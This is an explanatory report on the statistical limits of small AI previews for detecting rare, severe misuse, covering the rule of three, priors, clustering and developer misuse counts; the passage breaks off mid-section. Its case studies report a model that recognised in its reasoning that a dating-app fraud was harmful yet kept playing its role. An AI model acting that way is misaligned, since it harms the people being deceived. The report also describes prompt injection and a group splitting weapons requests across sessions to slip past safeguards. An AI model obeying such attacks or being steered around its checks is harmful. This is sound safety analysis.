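# Statistical limits of small previews for detecting rare, severe misuse of AI systems

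## What is a limited preview, and what is it expected to show?

A limited preview is a period before wider release when a developer gives an AI system only to trusted users, meaning people or organisations it has invited or vetted. OpenAI has worked this way since 2020, when it began giving outsiders access to its language model GPT-3 in a private beta (OpenAI, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, 2022). In August 2025 its rival Anthropic offered 1,000 paying subscribers a browser extension that lets its model Claude click and type for them (Anthropic, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*). Limited previews have since become common for the strongest models. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, 2026). In September 2026 Google allowed only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's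 *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A preview of a few thousand users is fairly large compared with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A limited preview is the first part of external deployment, when a company has tested a model internally and gives a limited group of outsiders access before general release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model in a sealed computing environment; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which outsiders get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

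Anthropic's browser extension illustrates what a limited preview can add to internal testing. Before the preview, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that the AI system carries them out. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% of the time with them. But Anthropic's staff had chosen those attacks, and Anthropic argued that internal testing cannot reproduce the requests people really make, the sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice. A preview with a thousand subscribers would expose the extension to situations that staff had not thought to test.

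This argument works better for prompt injection than for severe misuse, which means deliberately using a system to cause serious harm, for example by getting help with weapons or committing targeted fraud. Prompt injection comes from third parties, so carefully vetted users can still encounter it on the open web. In severe misuse the attacker is the user, so a preview can only show it if the developer has given an attacker access.

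At general release, the developer no longer chooses who gets access. Anyone in a supported country can sign up, as happened with GPT-3 when OpenAI dropped its waiting list.

During a preview, the developer collects four main kinds of data. Logs record users' requests and the answers they got. Flags come from safety classifiers, separate automated systems that flag or block harmful requests or outputs. User reports are complaints and comments, and account bans record cases where the developer decided that a user had broken the rules. One kind of data often leads to another. For example, OpenAI reported that in the 2022 preview of its image generator DALL·E 2, automated checks flagged under 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, which led to account deactivations.

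All four can miss severe misuse. Someone who got help with a fraud has no reason to complain. The logs contain the conversation, but a reviewer or classifier still has to recognise the fraud, and a letter impersonating a bank looks much like a genuine one. Bans count only the misuse that the developer caught. So when a developer reports seeing no severe misuse, there may have been none, or it may have gone unnoticed.

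### Three purposes

Developers run limited previews for three purposes, which their announcements tend to run together.

One purpose of a limited preview is to gather evidence that a system is safe enough to release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the goal of all testing before deployment, including small beta tests, as assessing the risks of deployment in order to decide whether to release. Another purpose is to learn about failures in order to fix them. Anthropic planned to use what it saw in its browser pilot to improve its classifiers, its models and the controls users have for granting permissions.

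The remaining purpose is to limit exposure while defenders prepare. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. A release like this can succeed even if OpenAI learns nothing new about the model, because the benefit comes from fixing the flaws.

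The purposes are easiest to tell apart when a preview ends without a known case of severe misuse. If the aim was to limit exposure, the preview succeeded. If the aim was to learn about failures, the result is somewhat disappointing, at least for severe misuse. If the aim was to gather evidence for release, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the preview was to turn up a case if the danger were real.

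The purposes also favor different designs. A smaller, more carefully vetted group limits exposure better but makes the preview weaker evidence about the general public, so no single number of users is best for both.

In practice, the purposes of a preview overlap. Anthropic wrote that it would widen access as it developed stronger safety measures and "build confidence through this limited preview", which combines repair and reassurance. The overlap is clearer in the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI restricted that model at the request of the Trump administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Those restrictions are meant to limit exposure, but Altman reportedly also tied the company's hopes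 for the next step to the limited release going well. If a good outcome becomes a reason to take the next step, the preview is also being used as evidence, which nobody designed it to provide.

Critics of small previews object mainly to this use of them as evidence. They doubt that a developer can learn much about rare, severe misuse from a preview that passes without incident. Few people dispute that outside users find faults that employees miss, or that having fewer users reduces the opportunities for abuse.

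### Base rate, severity and the choice of unit

The base rate of an event is the share of users, conversations or outputs in which it occurs. Its severity is the damage that one occurrence does. Common kinds of misuse can be much less severe than rare ones. For example, OpenAI found people using GPT-3 to write spam promoting dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. A single case of either does limited damage. Working help with a biological weapon would be far less common, but one case could be catastrophic.

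A base rate means little until someone states the unit. Suppose that one user in 10,000 wants help with a targeted fraud. Suppose also that every user holds 20 conversations a month, with five outputs in each, and that the fraudster spends one conversation on the fraud and gets one useful answer. The monthly base rate is then:

- 1 in 10,000 users
- 1 in 200,000 conversations
- 1 in 1,000,000 outputs

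A company that announces "one in a million" and a critic who objects that it is "one in ten thousand" can both be right about the same facts, even though the company's figure sounds a hundred times safer.

The unit also affects how much evidence a preview seems to contain. Under the same assumptions, 3,000 trusted users produce 300,000 outputs in a month. Finding nothing harmful in 300,000 outputs may reassure a developer more than it should, because the outputs come from only 3,000 people. Even a random sample of 3,000 people from the public would contain only 0.3 fraudsters on average, and collecting more outputs from the same people would not increase that number.

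For deliberate misuse, the user is usually the better unit to count, because the intention belongs to a person. Outputs or queries are more natural units for failures that anyone might trigger by accident. They are also more natural for measuring how often the model complies with a certain kind of request, which is why Jones and colleagues count queries.

The word "user" is also ambiguous. OpenAI noted that a user of its programming interface may be a developer who builds an application or a member of the public who talks to that application. A preview with 50 corporate partners could therefore have 50 users or many thousands, depending on whether the people who use the partners' applications are counted. Published figures on total use also mix units. OpenAI's count of weekly users refers to people, but those users make 1.5 billion images a week, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI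 Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. At that volume, an event that occurred in one image in a million would happen 1,500 times a week.

### Why a rare event can dominate the harm

Expected harm is the average damage one should anticipate over a given period. In the simplest version it is a product of three numbers:

expected harm = base rate per user × number of users × damage per case

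In an example with invented figures, a service with 1.2 billion users has two problems over one year. The first is a common nuisance, such as bad advice, that affects one user in 100 and does $5 of damage each time. The second is a severe misuse that one user in 100 million carries out, doing $50 million of damage each time.

| | Common nuisance | Severe misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate per user | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
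| Expected cases among 1.2 billion users | 12 million | 12 |
| Damage per case | $5 | $50 million |
| Expected harm | $60 million | $600 million |
| Expected cases among 3,000 preview users | 30 | 0.00003 |

The severe misuse is a million times rarer than the nuisance but accounts for ten times the harm. This is a problem for previews because, as the last row shows, the developer would see thirty cases of the nuisance, which is plenty to study, but almost certainly none of the severe misuse.

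The result depends on the figures. If the severe misuse did $1 million of damage, the nuisance would be the larger problem. The damage figure should also include only what the AI system adds, so it should leave out fraud that would have worked just as well with a search engine. Both numbers are very hard to estimate for weapons assistance. The calculation still shows that a low base rate is not by itself a reason to ignore an event.

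### The gap in scale

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI reported a "collective 1.2B weekly users" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). A preview of 3,000 people is one 400,000th of that. If a type of event happened once a week among all 1.2 billion users, it would happen about once every 7,700 years in the preview, assuming the same rate per user.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because some new models go only to paying customers at first. OpenAI has over 100 million of those, according to a Bloomberg report that the Chinese technology site ITHome relayed in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). They still outnumber the preview's participants by more than 33,000 to one. ChatGPT is also growing. An OpenAI product lead said that it had gained roughly 100 million users in each of two successive 30-day periods, as Free Press Journal reported. That is more than three million new,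 unvetted users a day, or about a thousand times the number of people in the preview.

### The two positions

Jones and colleagues argue that a model may give safe responses throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. Testers may ask different things from the public, but the researchers argue that the problem would remain even if both groups asked exactly the same kinds of things, because the model receives so many more requests after release. They add that even a single failure can be catastrophic for high-stakes risks.

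OpenAI argued in 2022 that starting with a small user base, along with other measures, lets a developer learn as much as possible about safety and policy and apply those lessons before larger launches. The company said that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, because the misuse often differed from the kinds it had feared most.

These positions are closer than they look, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, co-wrote both texts. Jones and colleagues grant that data from a beta test can partly correct for the mismatch between test queries and real ones, though not for changes in use over time. OpenAI wrote that there is "no silver bullet" for responsible deployment, and listed the small user base alongside risk analysis before release, limits on usage and reviews of past incidents. The texts differ mostly in emphasis,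 since OpenAI focuses on what a developer can learn from a preview, while Jones and colleagues focus on what a developer may conclude when a preview reveals no misuse.

OpenAI reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, but it did not say how many appeared during the private beta and how many only after access had widened. The number is therefore a good reason to monitor real use, but weaker evidence that a few thousand invited users will show what the public will do. When OpenAI ended the waiting list, it cited growing confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse, which doesn't indicate how many people would attempt it.

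## How rare an event can a few thousand users reveal?

Suppose that in a given week a share p of the public uses an AI system for some kind of severe misuse, and that a developer gives the system to n people picked at random. Each of them has a probability of 1 − p of not being a misuser. If they act independently of one another, the probability that none of the n is a misuser is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The probability that the preview contains at least one case is the remainder:

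chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, this is almost the same as 1 − e^(−np), where e is roughly 2.718. The probability therefore depends only on the product np, which is why the same percentages recur in the table below. A preview with ten times as many users has the same chance of containing an event that is ten times as rare.

| Rate per user | 300 users | 3,000 users | 30,000 users | 3 million users |
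|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% | 0.30% | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.30% | 26% |

A preview of 3,000 people is reasonably good for finding problems that affect at least 1 user in 1,000, but its usefulness drops quickly for rarer ones. The figures also overstate how much misuse a preview would detect, because developers don't pick users at random and vetting keeps out many of the people most likely to misuse the system.

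If one user in a million commits a certain severe misuse each week, a preview of 3,000 people has about a 0.3% chance of including at least one case in a given week. At the same rate, there would be about 1,200 cases a week among the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT weekly.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case within one week, the developer would need about 3 million users. It could instead keep the 3,000 users and wait 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, but waiting works only if each week brings a new chance that someone turns to misuse. If the misusers are a fixed group and none of them joined the preview, waiting doesn't help.

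### The rule of three

In practice a developer has the opposite problem. It knows that n users produced no case and wants to know how high p could still be. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean result would have been quite surprising, with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: if an event is absent from n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. The approximation is good even for small samples. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that with 20 trials it gives 15%, when the exact figure is 14%.

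If a preview finds no misuse among 3,000 users, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Among 1.2 billion people, that rate would mean 1.2 million misusers a week. For a preview with 1,000 subscribers, like Anthropic's browser pilot, the limit would be 1 in 333.

The limit is the highest rate that a clean preview can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. A clean preview of 3,000 people can't rule out 1.2 million misusers, but it doesn't suggest that there are that many. The 95% confidence means that if the rate were above 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 would contain at least one case at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 1,000.

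The rule became well known through medicine. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, an article about zero numerators, fractions such as 0 out of 167 where the event hasn't happened yet. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. It concerns a contrast agent, a substance that makes body structures show up better in medical images. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the standard agent. If the two agents had the same rate, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Doctors would need to see none in about 2,000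 patients to say with 95% confidence that the new agent was no worse.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the reports mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 120 in 1,000 in another. The surgeons called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend a technique as the method of choice based on a single such study. They objected only to relying on one study, so further studies at other hospitals that found no such injuries would have helped. A developer could likewise pool several previews if the systems and users were similar enough.

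### Expected number and probability

The expected number of cases, np, is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one case. The two are nearly equal when np is far below 1, and in the example of 3,000 users and a rate of one in a million, both are about 0.003. As np grows, the expected number rises further above the chance. Suppose a model answers a million queries a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The expected number of harmful answers is 1 per day, but the chance of at least one is only 63%. About 37% of days have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.

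*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a particular query. A footnote on why rare failures matter confuses the probability of seeing at least one failure with the expected number of failures. It equates 1 − (1 − ε)^n with nε = 1, where ε is the paper's symbol for the probability p. The left side is a probability of 0.63, and the right side is an expected number of 1. The error doesn't affect the paper's method, but a developer who planned a preview this way would overestimate the chance of seeing a rare failure.

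Total harm depends on the expected number of cases, but the chance of detecting misuse is the chance that at least one case appears in the preview. If the preview is just large enough for one expected case, the developer has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about three expected cases, which is where the 3 in the rule of three comes from.

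### Many conversations, few people

Counting conversations instead of users makes a clean preview look like stronger evidence than it is, because the rule of three assumes independent trials and one person's conversations are not independent. If 3,000 users each hold 20 conversations in a month, counting all 60,000 conversations seems to improve the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000.

Suppose that a preview has 3,000 users with 20 conversations each, and that 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse. If misuse is scattered at random among users, the preview has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one such conversation. Now suppose instead that 1 user in 10,000 is a misuser, and that all 20 of that user's conversations are misuse. The expected number of misuse conversations in the preview is still six, but the chance of seeing any is only 26%, because it depends on whether such a user is among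 the 3,000. Most previews would contain no misuse, and the rest would contain at least 20 misuse conversations.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between conversations held by the same user. It is 0 if one conversation reveals nothing about the user's others and 1 if a user's conversations are all misuse or all harmless. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 3,000 users and 20 conversations each:

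| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of conversations | 95% limit on the rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | about 20,700 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | about 5,700 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 | 20 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A developer can't measure ρ for severe misuse until it has seen several cases. After a preview that finds none, the cautious choice is to assume the worst-case ρ and use the number of users as the sample size.

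Even counting users can overstate how much a preview can reveal. If fraudsters worked in rings of four and each ring joined or stayed out together, 3,000 users would count as only about 750 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 1 in 250. Previews that recruit whole companies could have this problem, since colleagues share a line of work and often use the system for the same reasons.

### Cases that nobody recognises

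The detection probability is the chance that a sample contains at least one case that someone also recognises. The formula above gives this figure only if the developer recognises every case. If it recognises a share s of them, the rate of recognised cases is s × p, and the detection probability falls to:

1 − (1 − sp)^n

A clean preview then shows only that sp is below about 3/n, so the limit on p becomes 3/(sn). If the developer recognises 20% of cases, a clean preview of 3,000 users is consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 200, or 6 million people among 1.2 billion. For the misuse that one user in a million commits each week, the chance of detecting it in a week falls from 0.3% to 0.06%, and the number of users needed for a 95% chance rises from 3 million to 15 million.

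The 20% is an illustration. The real share is hard to measure because the developer would have to know about the cases it missed. The share is probably also much lower for fraud than for requests for help with a nerve agent.

For rare events, the detection probability depends on s and n only through their product, so recognising twice as many cases raises it as much as admitting twice as many users. Better recognition also doesn't require giving more people access to the system.

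### Starting from what people already believe

The rule of three ignores background knowledge, such as the belief that fewer than 1 user in 1,000 wants a biological weapon. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believes about the rate before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, which describes what one should believe afterwards.

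Winkler and colleagues recommend this approach when no cases have been observed. They use the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). It represents roughly the same knowledge as having seen *a* cases among *a* + *b* people. After observing *n* more people with no cases, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

For the contrast agent, they suggest a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the known rate for the old agent, and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. This is a Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution, which is like having seen 0.042 reactions among 28 patients. After the 167 patients with no reaction, the mean falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.11%, compared with the upper limit of 1.8% from the rule of three.

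Suppose an AI developer's best guess before a preview is a weekly rate of one in a million, represented by a Beta(0.01, 10,000) prior. After 3,000 users without a case, the distribution becomes Beta(0.01, 13,000), with a mean of about 0.77 in a million. Among 1.2 billion people, the expected number of cases falls from 1,200 a week to about 920. That is far more reassuring than 1.2 million, but nearly all of the difference comes from the prior rather than the preview.

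A single case would have had a much larger effect. The posterior would be Beta(1.01, 12,999), with a mean of about 1 in 13,000, nearly 80 times the developer's original guess. So a preview of this size can give strong evidence that a misuse is more common than the developer guessed, but only weak evidence that the guess was right.

The more firmly the developer held its original view, the less a clean preview changes the estimate. With the same mean but a prior worth only 1,000 users, 3,000 clean users would cut the estimate to 0.25 in a million, while with a prior worth a million users, the estimate would hardly move. Critics and developers who start from different priors can therefore disagree about the same clean preview even if both calculate correctly.

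Priors that statisticians consider neutral can give very different upper limits. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and after 3,000 users with no misuse it gives almost exactly the same limit as the rule of three. But it also assumes, before any data, an even chance that most of the public are misusers. Other neutral priors give much lower limits, in some cases arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when no events have been observed, and that analysts should state what they know and report the whole posterior instead of a single worst case.

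They also show that a pessimistic figure isn't always a cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 4,333, which gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their own estimate of 1 in 14,000, based on the screening record and what medical experts told them, gave a 5.3% chance, so the pessimistic figure made the illness look less likely. Similarly, a developer could make a monitor look better than it is by assuming that 1 user in 1,000 is a misuser when working out how many of the monitor's flags are genuine.

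Combining several limits creates another problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the result is more pessimistic than the 5% level the rule of three is meant to have. For example, if 3,000 users show none of five kinds of misuse, the limit for each kind is 1 in 1,000, and adding the five limits gives 5 in 1,000. But because none of the users showed misuse of any kind on the list, the rule can be applied once to all five kinds together, which limits the total to 1 in 1,000.

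### The precedent of software reliability

Engineers had a very similar argument about software in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether testing could ever show that the software in an aircraft or a nuclear reactor was reliable enough. They used the same formula as above, with program inputs in place of users. The usual requirement was a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

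The resulting testing times are impractical. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. A developer might hope to do the same by repairing a system during a preview. In a program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. But the common bugs turn up first, and each remaining one takes longer to find. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove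 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Faster testing helps in special cases. If a system receives only one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Language models can also answer test queries quickly, but a developer can't increase the rate at which members of the public decide to commit fraud. Butler and Finelli add that someone has to judge whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. Similarly, misuse during a preview only counts as evidence if someone recognises it.

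The remaining option was redundancy, in which three teams would each write their own version of a program and the system would follow the majority. If each version failed on one input in a million and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. For very reliable systems, testing could not confirm independence either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers who tested for 100 years would most likely see no shared failure. The same problem arises when an AI developer multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards, because a request phrased cleverly enough to get past the model may also get past the safety classifier.

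Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could disprove an assumption such as independence but never confirm it for software this reliable. Engineers could either settle for a requirement low enough to test or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment. Butler and Finelli didn't claim that the software was unsafe or that other kinds of evidence were worthless. They accepted that engineers would have to choose between redundancy and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. But they said this choice would rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment could confirm.

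Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They allowed somewhat more explicitly for other evidence, arguing that test results combined with knowledge of a system's structure and how it was built could justify a stronger claim than testing alone, but still not one strong enough for the most demanding uses. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

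Some engineers thought this pessimism could go too far. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's position, because they did not object to measuring failure rates high enough for a feasible test to measure.

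A preview with 3,000 randomly chosen users is enough to rule out a misuse that 1 user in 1,000 commits each week, provided that the developer recognises the cases. To rule out a misuse that 1 user in a million commits each week, the developer has to get most of its confidence from other sources, and it should be able to say what they are.

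## How often does severe misuse occur, and would it occur in a preview?

The chance that a preview contains severe misuse depends on p, the share of users who commit it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for p. Both publish counts of the misuse they have found, which are probably the best public evidence on the question, but they count different things and neither gives a rate per user.

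### What developers count

OpenAI mostly counts networks, which are groups of linked accounts working on the same operation. It disrupted and reported over 40 of them between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Some developed malware, some ran scams, and others spread covert propaganda. A year earlier, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported more than 20 operations since the start of 2024.

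OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers seven operations, two of them scams, and its *June 2026 Threat Report* covers influence campaigns linked to China. In October 2026, OpenAI banned clusters of accounts it had traced to Russia and Iran but didn't disclose how many accounts there were, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

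The number of accounts Anthropic reports banning has varied widely. It was 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the following six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It was 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition), then rose almost eightfold to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

Most of these bans probably don't involve severe misuse. The grounds for a ban in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeatedly violating the usage policy, breaking the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. Some bans are also mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

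For a study of cyberattacks, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025. If the 832 include nearly all the accounts banned for cyber misuse, roughly 1 ban in 2,600 was for cyber misuse.

Anthropic also publishes case studies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes six cases of work on conventional weapons and five of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable or novel, and warns that they aren't typical.

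| Developer | What it counted | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Networks disrupted and reported | February 2024 to October 2025 | over 40 |
| Anthropic | Accounts banned for any reason | January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |
| Anthropic | Accounts banned for cyber misuse, in one dataset | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 |
| Anthropic | Conventional-weapons cases chosen for publication | December 2025 to August 2026 | 6 |
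| Anthropic | Biology cases chosen for publication | December 2025 to August 2026 | 5 |

The counts of networks and cases are lower bounds, because a company can only count what it detects and publishes only part of that. A rate of two networks a month may depend as much on how many cases OpenAI's investigators can handle as on how many networks exist. The number of bans is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because it includes many accounts that did nothing severe and leaves out every misuser that Anthropic missed.

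Even the lower bounds may include cases that weren't severe misuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the biologists in its five cases intended harm. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given new offensive capabilities to the attackers in the cyber cases of its October 2025 report.

### Why a network is not a user

Dividing 40 networks by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gives one network per 30 million users. But p is a share of people, and OpenAI doesn't say how many people the networks contained. With ten people in each, the rate would be 1 in 3 million. With a hundred, it would be 1 in 300,000, and if OpenAI had also found only a tenth of the networks, it would be 1 in 30,000. The published count is compatible with all of these rates, and the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen users include at least one of these people rises from 0.01% at 1 in 30 million to about 10% at 1 in 30,000.

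Knowing the average number of accounts per operation wouldn't help much, because the number varies so widely. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to distil (copy the abilities of) the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). At the other extreme, Anthropic reported that one subscriber in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service.

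Accounts don't match people very well either. One account in Anthropic's biology cases belonged to a reseller, who used it to pass on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A group of Russian freelancers writing software for a swarm of attack drones had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary work. In another case, criminals who had stolen a company's access key used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a count of users would have included them as an honest customer.

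### Fraud

Fraud appears regularly in these reports. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company disrupted networks over three months that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

Fraud can look harmless in the logs, and the clearest example is a Chinese studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run about three in four of the profiles on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged customers to keep conversations going. Paid workers ran the other profiles and could appear on video calls when a customer became suspicious. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 of the Claude-run personas, which had sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people.

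The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model kept playing its role. An investigator who read a thousand of the messages would have seen a lot of flirting, but would not have recognised the fraud without also knowing what the apps promised their customers.

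OpenAI has the same problem with what it calls the "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or part of a crime. In one operation, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that their targets had lost to earlier scams. OpenAI found that they used ChatGPT most often to translate messages. Searching the logs for mentions of scams would also flag the many people who paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT to ask whether they are genuine. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them.

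The damage from a scam happens outside the logs, when a victim transfers money. OpenAI believes that a Cambodian network posing as a dating agency probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it couldn't verify their figures. Such accounts can mislead. CNA reported that the operators of the Russian influence campaign asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them.

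For this reason, the first sign of a fraud often has to come from somewhere else. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of another Cambodian operation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Such leads take time, since a victim has to notice the loss and report it, and someone then has to connect it to an account with an AI developer. The report could easily arrive after a month-long preview has ended, so the absence of known fraud in a preview is weak evidence that even its own participants committed none.

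### Weapons assistance

Attempts to get help with weapons seem to be much rarer than fraud, and some are easier to recognise. Safety classifiers can look for mentions of particular pathogens or explosives, whereas romance scams have no distinctive vocabulary. But the people behind the most serious cases tend to know what the developer is looking for.

In the most advanced of Anthropic's conventional-weapons cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across many sessions so that no single one revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. Anthropic learned that the test had apparently failed because the group came back to Claude within hours to work out why. A successful test might not have left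 Anthropic any such evidence, and the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

In biology, it can be unclear whether a case is misuse. One user had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The project would identify genes that help these viruses evade the immune system, and that knowledge can be used to weaken a virus or to make it more dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

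The researchers themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A definition of misuse that depends on the user's intention would not cover their work.

For weapons assistance, even an accurate count of attempts would be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 1%. If a more capable model raises the chance per attempt to 1%, the yearly chance rises to almost 10% with the same number of attempts. A single success could do more damage than all the fraud in the logs, so the developer needs to know how much the model improves an attempt's chance of success.

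### How vetting changes the sample

So far, the calculations have treated preview users as a random sample of the public. A simple mixture model shows what happens when they aren't. It divides the public into two groups: would-be misusers, who would misuse the system if they had the chance, and everyone else, who never would. If q is the share of would-be misusers and r is the probability that one of them misuses the system in a given period, the overall rate is:

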